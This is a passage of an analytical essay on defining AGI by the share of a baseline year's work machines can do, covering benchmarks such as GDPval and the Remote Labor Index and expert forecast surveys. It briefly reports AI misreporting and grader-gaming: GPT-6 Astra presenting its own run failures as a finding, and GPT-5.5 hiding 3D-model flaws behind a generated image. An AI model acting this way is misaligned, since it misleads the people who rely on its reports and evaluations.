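The OECD updated its test between the two rounds, adding more digital texts and interactive material. To keep the results comparable, it repeated a substantial number of the old questions and widened the margin of error to allow for the changes. To rate AI, it has also asked computer scientists which of the survey's questions machines could answer. Anyone who says that AI reads better than the average adult should therefore specify which round's adults they mean.

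Changes in people's abilities matter less than the choice of person, at least while AI is improving quickly. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score in two years, whereas people's scores have moved by a few points a decade. The choice of norms can still change the result in a close case. If the definition's author has kept sample work from the baseline year, a judge can avoid this problem by comparing the machine's work directly with those samples.

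### Which tools

In these comparisons, "unaided" can describe either the machine or the human. In Karnofsky's clause about the work of 2016, it describes a machine that works without human help. An unaided human usually means a person working without AI. It can't mean working without any tools, because a dentist needs a drill and a bookkeeper needs at least a ledger. "Without AI" is also vague, since the search engines and translation software of 2016 already relied on machine learning.

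A clearer rule is to give the worker the tools that were ordinary for the job in the baseline year. Under this rule, an office worker in 2016 has a search engine, a spreadsheet and a spell checker. An office worker in 2026 also has AI agents that can carry out long tasks.

If the human worker may use the AI being tested, the AI can hardly win on quality. The worker can always submit the AI's output unchanged, and does better whenever they catch and fix a mistake. This comparison measures whether people still add anything, which is useful for an employer to know. But an AI that could do all the work of 2016 as well as the people who did it might fail this test for years.

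Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human in the comparison should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For example, to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. This comparison is right for a regulator deciding what to allow on the roads today, but for a fixed baseline, the realistic alternative is a driver with the aids of the baseline year.

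Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools as the machine, and would test the machine with whatever tools its maker built in. They admit that this has an odd result, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Allowing tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, since questions meant to measure memory for historical events don't measure it if the answers can be found by web search. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and treat web search as a workaround that hides a model's unreliable recall and its inability to learn from experience.

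These objections matter more for measuring a mind than for measuring work. A lawyer doesn't mind whether a paralegal remembers a case or looks it up, as long as it is the right case, and should judge a machine the same way.

The machine's equipment can make as much difference as the worker's. In September 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against various proposed tests of AGI. One was ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The automatable share depends on what the machines of a given year can do, so the comparison should use the better setup, provided no person helps the machine.

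People who will work without AI are becoming harder to find. METR (2026) reports on its attempt to repeat an experiment with experienced programmers. In both versions, the programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began that August with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out a slowdown.

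METR doesn't trust the new figures. A growing share of programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks in case METR made them do the work without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that forbade AI. Another said that working without it was "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true benefit is larger than it measured. Some participants also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

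METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and believes this added to the problem by making programmers choosier. In future it may pay more, run shorter and more intensive experiments, or set the tasks itself. Setting the tasks would stop programmers from holding back the ones they dread, but it wouldn't bring in those who refuse to do any work without AI.

This makes a 2016 baseline hard to apply. A judge in 2030 could hire people to work without AI, but those who agreed might not be typical, and they would be out of practice. They might do worse than workers in 2016 did with the same tools, which would make the test too easy for the machine. The remedy is again to record people at work in the baseline year, including how long they take and which tools they use. Employers could still do this for many occupations if the definition is written today, but a judge using a 2016 baseline would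 have to rely on whatever finished work and timesheets have survived.

### At what cost

Karnofsky's clause requires the machine to cost about as much as employing people, but it doesn't specify which year's wages set the limit. A judge could use wages from the baseline year, adjusted for inflation, or wages at the time of the test. Automation affects wages at the time of the test, so the same machine could pass by one measure and fail by the other.

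This example uses invented figures for two occupations. In it, prices have risen by 40% since the baseline year. Machines have taken over most bookkeeping, and the remaining bookkeepers have had to accept lower pay, while demand for care has pushed up the pay of care assistants. The machine's cost is the price of having it do the work a person does in an hour.

| | Baseline wage | Adjusted for inflation | Current wage | Machine's cost |
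|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bookkeeper | $20 | $28.00 | $15 | $22 |
| Care assistant | $12 | $16.80 | $25 | $20 |

If the machine must cost no more than the person, the bookkeeping machine passes only on adjusted baseline wages, and the care machine passes only on current wages.

The result for bookkeeping is perverse, since the machine fails only because machines have already lowered bookkeepers' pay. If wages eventually settled at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker, as in Restrepo's model, no machine could meet a rule that it must be cheaper than a person. Adjusted baseline wages avoid this problem, and they suit a definition whose tasks and weights also come from the baseline year. The current wage is still worth reporting because it indicates whether an employer would buy the machine today.

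Hendrycks and colleagues leave cost out of their definition of AGI. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people.

An hourly wage is only a rough measure of what a worker costs, because employers also pay taxes and cover training, office space and unproductive hours. The price of a single attempt by a machine is incomplete too, because some attempts fail. If each attempt at a task costs $2 and one in five succeeds, an acceptable result costs $10 on average, plus the cost of identifying it. The fairest comparison is therefore between the worker's and the machine's full cost for one acceptable piece of work.

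The comparison also needs a time limit. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that books a flight in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. A slow machine might be cheap and accurate but still useless at a reception desk, because callers would hang up before it answered. The machine should finish within the time the job allowed in the baseline year.

Pay also differs between countries, which matters for a definition that covers the whole world. A machine that costs $10,000 a year is far cheaper than an office worker who earns $60,000 but far more expensive than a farm worker who earns $2,000. A judge who used a single world average for pay could pass the machine for both kinds of work. If the judge compares its cost with the local pay of the people who did each task, the machine passes for the office work and fails for the farm work.

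## Testing machines against the baseline year's work

A judge who has chosen the year, the tasks, their weights and the human worker for comparison must still find out which tasks machines can do. Nobody can test a machine on every task in O\*NET, so any figure for the automatable share is an estimate. Researchers have estimated it by testing machines on samples of real work, asking people to rate which tasks machines could do, and making inferences from AI revenue. Samples provide the best evidence, but the existing ones cover too little of the economy to show whether machines can do most of its work.

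### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI built its test *GDPval* from the work of 44 American office occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contributed over 5% of GDP in the second quarter of 2024, then chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. The wage figures are for May 2024, so 2024 is in effect the baseline year.

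Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation rank unlabeled work from the human and the machine, and each comparison takes over an hour. The graders may sometimes guess which is which, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

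The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly for pay. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) collected them largely by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours. Three evaluators compare the machine's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's version as at least as good.

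RLI has no single baseline year. Most of the projects with a known date come from the five years before the test appeared, so a judge with a 2020 baseline could use only the oldest ones.

Neither GDPval nor RLI includes physical work. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on conversation, unwritten know-how or a company's own software, and RLI leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues. Only the payments and insurance forms, which take up 10 of the dental receptionist's 40 hours, could plausibly appear in either test.

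### Results up to late 2026

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first GDPval results, with graders preferring its work or calling a tie in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74.1%, according to Towards AI's *GPT-5.2 Arrives with a Breakthrough on GDPVal and long context*. OpenAI has since developed an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on v2 than its predecessor, but it gives no score for either model, so the gain doesn't show what share of the work GPT-6.2 Astra can do.

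The best agent in the first RLI results, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. It earned a smaller share of the available money, 1.2% ($1,720 of $143,991), because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 16.1%, and Opus 4.8 was second at 8.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators could assess Fable 5 on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%.

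Better models account for only part of that rise. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a new setup in which a second AI reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 16.1% is probably too low for models in late 2026.

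The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

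Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general AI ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is a small employer with unusually technical work, so the result is weak evidence about the wider economy, but it is stronger evidence that a high score on general benchmarks doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

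| Test | What the score counts | First best result | Latest result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GDPval | Comparisons that the machine wins or ties against an expert | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74.1% (December 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects that a client would accept as at least as good | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| Epoch's own tasks | Requirements met, on average | 65% (October 2026) | No model met the employee standard (November 2026) |

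### Why the scores differ

GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval but only 1.7% on RLI, so most of the gap comes from the tests themselves.

One reason is that the two benchmarks contain different types of work. GDPval has many documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit language models. Many RLI projects require the machine to look at a building, an animation or a game and notice what is wrong with it. Mazeika and colleagues describe videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. They judged 46% of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete, and about 18% had corrupted files.

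Scores also depend on how much information the request contains. GDPval gives the machine everything it needs to know, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. AA-Briefcase, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, spreads the information over thousands of emails, messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the top-scoring model in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

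The scoring rules differ as well. On GDPval, a machine exactly as good as the experts would win about half the comparisons if there were no ties. A score of 74% doesn't mean that the machine can do 74% of the tasks, because it may have done some of the others well enough for an employer and still lost to a better human. The experts also had to show a record of recognition and promotion, so they were probably better than the median worker.

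Requiring a machine to succeed on every one of several attempts makes the rule stricter. IBTimes UK reports that on a test of financial spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would correspond to about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. Whoever writes a definition has to decide whether a machine that is right nine times out of ten can do the task, and the decision should depend on the consequences of the error.

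RLI's rule comes closest to what a human-benchmarked definition needs, because it is based on whether someone would accept the work. But it compares the work with a finished project by an experienced professional. Another freelancer given the same briefs would presumably fail some too, so a fair test would also measure how often median workers pass.

### What a partial test can settle

A test tells a judge directly only about the work it represents. Suppose it represents a share c of the baseline year's wages, and machines pass a share p of it. The tested work contributes cp to the automatable share. The untested work, 1 − c, could contribute nothing or all of itself, so

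cp ≤ A(t, b) ≤ cp + (1 − c)

With c = 0.4 and p = 0.8, the share lies between 32% and 92%. The machines could therefore fall on either side of a 50% threshold, even though they passed 80% of the test. The table gives this case and four others, with a 90% threshold for comparison.

| Wages represented (c) | Passed (p) | Possible automatable share | Over half? | Over 90%? |
|---:|---:|---:|:---:|:---:|
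| 0.40 | 0.80 | 32% to 92% | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 28% to 88% | Unsettled | No |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 56% to 86% | Yes | No |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 14% to 44% | No | No |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 92% to 97% | Yes | Yes |

A test that represents less than half of baseline wages can't show whether machines meet a majority threshold, even if they pass or fail every task, because the answer still depends on the untested work. A 90% threshold is easier to rule out than to confirm. Machines miss it if they fail tested work worth more than 10% of wages, but showing that they meet it requires a test that represents at least 90% of wages.

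Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, out of total American wages of somewhat over $10 trillion, so its c is at most about 0.3. The true figure is lower, because an occupation counted as digital if 60% of its tasks were, and GDPval excludes some of the digital tasks too. Treating the 74.1% as a pass rate, which is generous in some ways and harsh in others, gives a range of 22% to 92%. For a definition that covers the whole world, where labour income is about $50 trillion, c is at most 0.06 and the range is 4% to 98%. A judge could argue that accountants elsewhere do similar work, which would raise c, but GDPval doesn't test that assumption.

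Limiting the definition to computer work would raise c but make the claim much narrower. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* takes AGI to mean AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. It judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies, but notes that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

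The bounds assume that p is accurate for the work the test represents, but p has a margin of error. Evaluators assessed Fable 5 on 218 projects. If these were a random sample, the true figure behind its 16.1% could easily be anywhere from 11% to 21%. The sample wasn't random, because the projects came from people willing to sell their past work, and the researchers discarded over half of those they first collected.

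### Ratings by people and by machines

Where tests are missing, experts can judge which tasks or occupations machines could do. Such ratings take so little work that they can cover the whole economy, and Frey and Osborne's estimate relied on them.

In the case with c = 0.4 and p = 0.8, suppose the untested 60% of wages consists of 35% for physical and care work and 25% for office work that involves other people. Raters think machines can do at most 5% of the physical and care work and between 20% and 60% of the rest. The automatable share then lies between

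0.32 + 0 + (0.25 × 0.20) = 37%

and

0.32 + (0.35 × 0.05) + (0.25 × 0.60) = 49%

The machines now fall short of the one-half threshold. But this result depends on the raters, and a small error at the upper end would make it uncertain again.

Raters make two kinds of mistake. They may overlook tasks that machines can do, and they may approve tasks that machines can't. If the true share is s, raters recognise a fraction h of the feasible tasks, and they wrongly approve a fraction f of the others, the reported share is

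r = sh + (1 − s)f

With s = 20%, h = 90% and f = 20%, the raters report 34%. Most tasks in this example are beyond machines, so even a modest rate of wrong approvals adds a lot. The remedy is to draw some rated tasks at random, test machines on them and estimate h and f. Rearranging the formula then recovers the true share:

s = (r − f) / (h − f) = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20

The correction works only for machines of about the same date, because raters' mistakes change as machines improve. Raters also need to be asked a clear question. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-4o classify every O\*NET task as digital or not, following a method used in 2023 by Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. A task can be digital, or take half as long with AI, and still need a person throughout, so ratings of this kind don't measure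 the automatable share.

Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital ratings against economists' established classification of tasks. The tasks rated as digital tended to involve more non-routine mental work and less manual work. This supports the claim that the ratings identify computer work, but it doesn't show whether a machine can do that work.

### Inference from revenue and output

In 2023, Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. There doesn't seem to be a later estimate by the same method. Repeating it would require three figures: the yearly revenue R from AI that replaces paid work, the total wages W, and AI's price k as a fraction of what people charge for the same work. The share of work that AI is doing is then

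R / (kW)

If R is $200 billion and W is $50 trillion, AI is doing 0.4% of the work if it costs as much as people, 4% if it costs a tenth as much, and 40% if it costs a hundredth as much.

Nobody knows k well enough to choose between these answers. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, so customers who switched might get similar work for a twentieth of the price. On AA-Briefcase, the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for the cheapest model to over $31 for Fable 5, although the cheaper models did worse. Even with a reliable k, the formula would estimate only the work AI already does. AI may be able to do much more, so the result is a lower limit on what is feasible.

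Economic output is an even later signal. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity. They think AI may spread faster because companies can distribute software almost instantly.

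Mazeika and colleagues propose "autoflation", a measure that uses prices but does not depend on adoption. It is the percentage fall in the cost of completing RLI's set of projects when each one goes to the cheapest option that produces acceptable work. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for one project and $900 for another, and AI can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. The set of projects stays fixed, like the basket in a Laspeyres price index. Autoflation was close to zero in 2025. A definition with a condition on cost could use it alongside the pass rate.

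### When a task counts as feasible

Some tests give the machine a task and check the result, but an employer would usually prepare first by connecting the machine to files, writing instructions and changing how staff pass on work. Davidson allows for this preparation by saying that AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow adjustments, and could finish them within a year by making them a priority.

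The dental receptionist's phone work shows how the profit condition works. It takes 16 hours a week at $20 an hour, or about $16,600 a year. Suppose an AI system does it for $5,000 a year but costs $40,000 to connect to the practice's phones and appointment book. The practice saves $11,600 a year and recovers the connection cost in nearly three and a half years. A chain of ten practices that could share that cost would recover it in about four months. The single practice might not call the system profitable, even though the chain almost certainly would.

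Davidson's wording doesn't specify a payback period or the size of the organisation. That hardly matters in a forecast of the world economy, but a definition could avoid disputes by requiring, for example, that the investment pay for itself within three years for an employer of median size. The definition should also count products that a supplier could sell to many small employers, because otherwise tasks in small firms would seem less feasible than they are.

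The one-year limit excludes work that would require employers to rebuild a factory or wait for a new kind of robot. It doesn't settle whether licensing laws count, since changing a law is neither engineering work nor a workflow change. A definition meant to measure what machines can do should explicitly ignore such laws.

"Readily" also affects how to read the test scores. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points with a prompt that told it to check its work and inspect the layout of its files. Employers with a year to prepare could probably gain more, so scores from a quick trial probably understate what machines can readily do. Savings from using a machine alongside an expert don't count. In one GDPval scenario, an expert tries the model, reviews the output and does the task personally if it isn't good enough. This can save the employer money, but every task still needs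 an expert, so the machine isn't doing the work unaided.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, uses a stricter criterion. Machines must feasibly be able to do over 90% of the roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted them. Naming the year makes the criterion clearer than most definitions. But it counts whole jobs, so it is much harder to meet than one that requires 90% of tasks.

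The source to cite for the 90% threshold is Aguilera Briones, although the threshold is sometimes attributed to a 2025 RAND report on AGI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues, who drafted their RAND report in late 2025 and published it in 2026, define AGI as systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above the human level. Their chapter on definitions contains neither a 90% threshold nor a baseline year. It separates the existence of a capability from its deployment and its effects on society, so the emphasis on feasibility is compatible with RAND's approach. Another RAND report, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), uses "most economically useful cognitive work", also without a baseline year.

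Aguilera Briones applied the framework to evidence from 2024 and 2025 and found that economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence of AI replacing labour. That is too cautious for the 90% threshold. Care, cleaning and construction make up well over a tenth of the roles of 2025, and no machine can do them unaided, so current machines clearly fall short. Computer work alone might be enough to show this. If work is counted by wages, Fable 5's score on RLI would put machines below the 90% threshold even if RLI represented just 12% of the work of 2025.

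### How a test set ages

A test for a fixed baseline has to last for decades, but most tests of AI don't. Sarma and colleagues observe that models often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years. Developers may also train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for the 220 GDPval tasks that experts graded. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, which helps, but a developer may still learn something about a private test each time its model is tested. If OpenAI used 220 fresh tasks for every round, its full set of 1,320 would last six rounds.

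Testers also remove tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing such tasks is a mistake when the baseline is fixed, because it excludes the work that machines have learned, though it makes sense for an employer who wants to know what AI still can't do. Suppose a test has ten tasks of equal weight and machines learn one a year. If the tester removes each task once machines can do it, the machines score zero every year, even after learning half of the original tasks.

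Replacing easy tasks with harder ones causes the same problem, so scores from GDPval v2 should not be used to continue the GDPval record. A judge can keep the old tasks for the verdict and use the new ones to track progress.

The human standard can also change over time, because professionals who produce references today may use AI. If the median proofreader in the earlier example finds 95 errors with AI instead of 80 without it, the machine that found 84 now fails, although neither the proof nor the machine has changed. Some of RLI's more recent projects may already have this problem, since designers and programmers were using AI tools by then. References from before 2023 are safer, and the older ones should include a date and a list of the tools used.

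Patwardhan and colleagues also mention the possibility of replacing the human reference with increasingly strong models, so that the test can always measure further improvement. The test would then compare models with each other rather than with people.

Finally, tests such as GDPval need graders from the occupation being tested, who become scarce as that occupation shrinks. Those who remain may judge the work by newer standards. A "reasonable client" who can get a logo from AI in a minute may expect more from a paid designer than clients did in 2020.

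AI graders can't yet replace human graders. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% at which the experts agreed with each other. On RLI's harder projects, AI graders ranked the new models in the right order but scored them far too high. They gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its true score of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times its true score. Developers had calibrated the grader on older models, and that calibration didn't hold for newer ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an attractive picture from an image generator to cover up flaws in a 3D model. To notice the flaws, a grader had to open the 3D model in the right software, which is the kind of work that AI agents still do badly.

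Samples of work kept from the baseline year can help check later graders' standards if they include rejected pieces and the original graders' reasons. The later graders can mark some of the old pieces without knowing the original verdicts. If they accept 60% and the original graders accepted 50% of the same pieces, their standard is looser, and the judge can retrain them before they see the machine's work.

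## Comparing forecasts made in different years

Two forecasts of human-level AI made years apart may concern different events. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The experts gave even odds of HLMI by about 2040. Another group of researchers, surveyed in 2016, gave even odds by 2061 for what was also called HLMI, but was defined as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because the definitions and the kinds of people surveyed both differed, the later date does not necessarily mean that experts had pushed their forecasts back by two decades.

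### The main surveys, 2012 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Only 29 of them were among the 100 most-cited researchers in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI, which is likely to attract people who expect AGI soon.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's choice of respondents had made their dates too early. In early 2017 he put the same definition to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI. Their median dates for a 50% chance of AI meeting the definition were 2061, 2065 and 2039, respectively. All three groups saw the same definition at the same time, so the choice of respondents alone can move the date by more than twenty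 years. The difference between Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and the AI authors' 2061 is therefore weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

AI Impacts began its own series of surveys in 2016, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers responded to the first one. The series counts HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition doesn't specify a year, so the workers might be those of 2016 or those employed when the machines arrive. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team has kept almost all of its questions identical since 2016. This makes the series the best record of how researchers' expectations have changed.

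Two other surveys did tie the work to a year. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, collected 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. They asked about all the unique tasks that people are "currently paid to do", which makes 2018 the baseline. The median respondent thought AI could already feasibly do 21.5% of those tasks, and expected 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. These are estimates of A(2018, 2018), A(2023, 2018) and A(2028, 2018), except that each task seems to count equally however many people do it.

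The same respondents gave even odds of AI doing half of the tasks within 10 years (by 2028), 90% of them within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068). Raising the threshold from 50% to 99% therefore moved the date by 40 years, with the same people, survey year and tasks. Requiring one broadly capable system instead of many narrow ones mattered less, moving the 90% forecast from 25 years to 32.5 and leaving the 99% forecast at 50.

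*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that used the most carefully dated wording of the period. Its definition required machines to be collectively able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks, taken from O\*NET, better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060.

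AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which expanded from two publication venues to six. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. That survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples.

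| Year of survey | Respondents | Even odds of machines doing every task | Even odds of machines doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The gap in the last column is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts calls the second event "full automation of labour" and defines it in nearly the same words as HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ so much, but they suggest several possible reasons, some of which can be tested with their data.

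The gap between the task and occupation forecasts also appears in the raw answers from 2023, so the statistical method isn't responsible for it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance. Their median answer was 20 years when the question was about every task and 70 when it was about every occupation.

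The format of the question doesn't explain the gap either, although it affects the answers a great deal. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to name a year for a given probability, and the other half to name a probability for a given year. For HLMI, the first format gave even odds in 17 years and the second in 34 years. Both questions used both formats equally, so the effect should make both dates later, not just one.

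Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Perhaps those who answered about occupations allowed for wars and other disasters. In the raw answers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of machines doing every occupation within 50 years. For disruption alone to bring 50% down to 10%, respondents would have to think it 80% likely:

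0.50 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.10

Few researchers can have been that pessimistic about the future of science.

Some respondents may have been thinking of adoption. Both questions say "Think feasibility, not adoption", but Sarma and colleagues at RAND still describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and people filling in a survey quickly could have misread it the same way. Adoption would have to be extremely slow, though, to account for a 69-year gap. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that less than ten years will separate AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that actually does half of them. Getting to every occupation would take longer, especially if the law reserves some for humans, so this misreading could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

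Respondents may also have thought of physical work when asked about "occupations" but not when asked about "tasks", though the jobs they named give little sign of this. When AI Impacts asked them for an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). If they had been thinking mainly of physical work, plumbers and electricians should have come near the top.

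The order of the questions fits the evidence better. Before giving a date for every occupation, respondents had considered four occupations and then tried to think of the hardest occupation they could. Respondents who gave a date for every task had no such prompt, and they don't seem to have looked for the hardest task on their own. In the same survey, the aggregate forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years. This was three years longer than the forecast for *every* task, which should include solving such a problem. Solving such a problem actually took three years. An experiment could test this explanation by asking half of the respondents to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer the HLMI question. If their dates differed from the other half's by decades, the order of the questions would explain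 much of the gap.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different ways of asking about one event and combines the answers, which gives a median of 2073. His practical reason is that a combined figure would stop people from choosing the date they prefer. Of seven publications he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks and the seventh gave both. Keeping the two series separate is better for comparing forecasts over time, though, because a combined date could hide a change in either one.

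### Recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the newest expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI settles most of the choices involved in using human performance as a benchmark. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. The event to forecast was that more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

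The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median date of 2050. The 2050 date isn't comparable with the dates in the table above because it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 roughly corrects for this, lowering the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% and by 2065 from 75% to 60%. The chance then reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

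Other recent forecasts are much earlier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for HLMI among participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise. Its HLMI only has to be better than humans at every *cognitive* task, so the date isn't directly comparable with those in the AI Impacts series, although both use the label HLMI.

The organisation's own forecast, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, compares AI with the best human experts. All its contributors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard is harder than the one in most of the surveys, because AI has to beat the best experts instead of a median worker, yet the forecast date is earlier. The definition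 can't explain the earlier date, since a forecaster who expects AI to pass the harder test in 2027 must expect it to pass an easier one on the same tasks by then. The requirement that AGI be on sale at a limited price might account for a few years of the difference from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but most of that difference must be a disagreement about the pace of progress.

The recent record favours the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers only a short period, and people who were too cautious about those 18 months could still be right about 2050.

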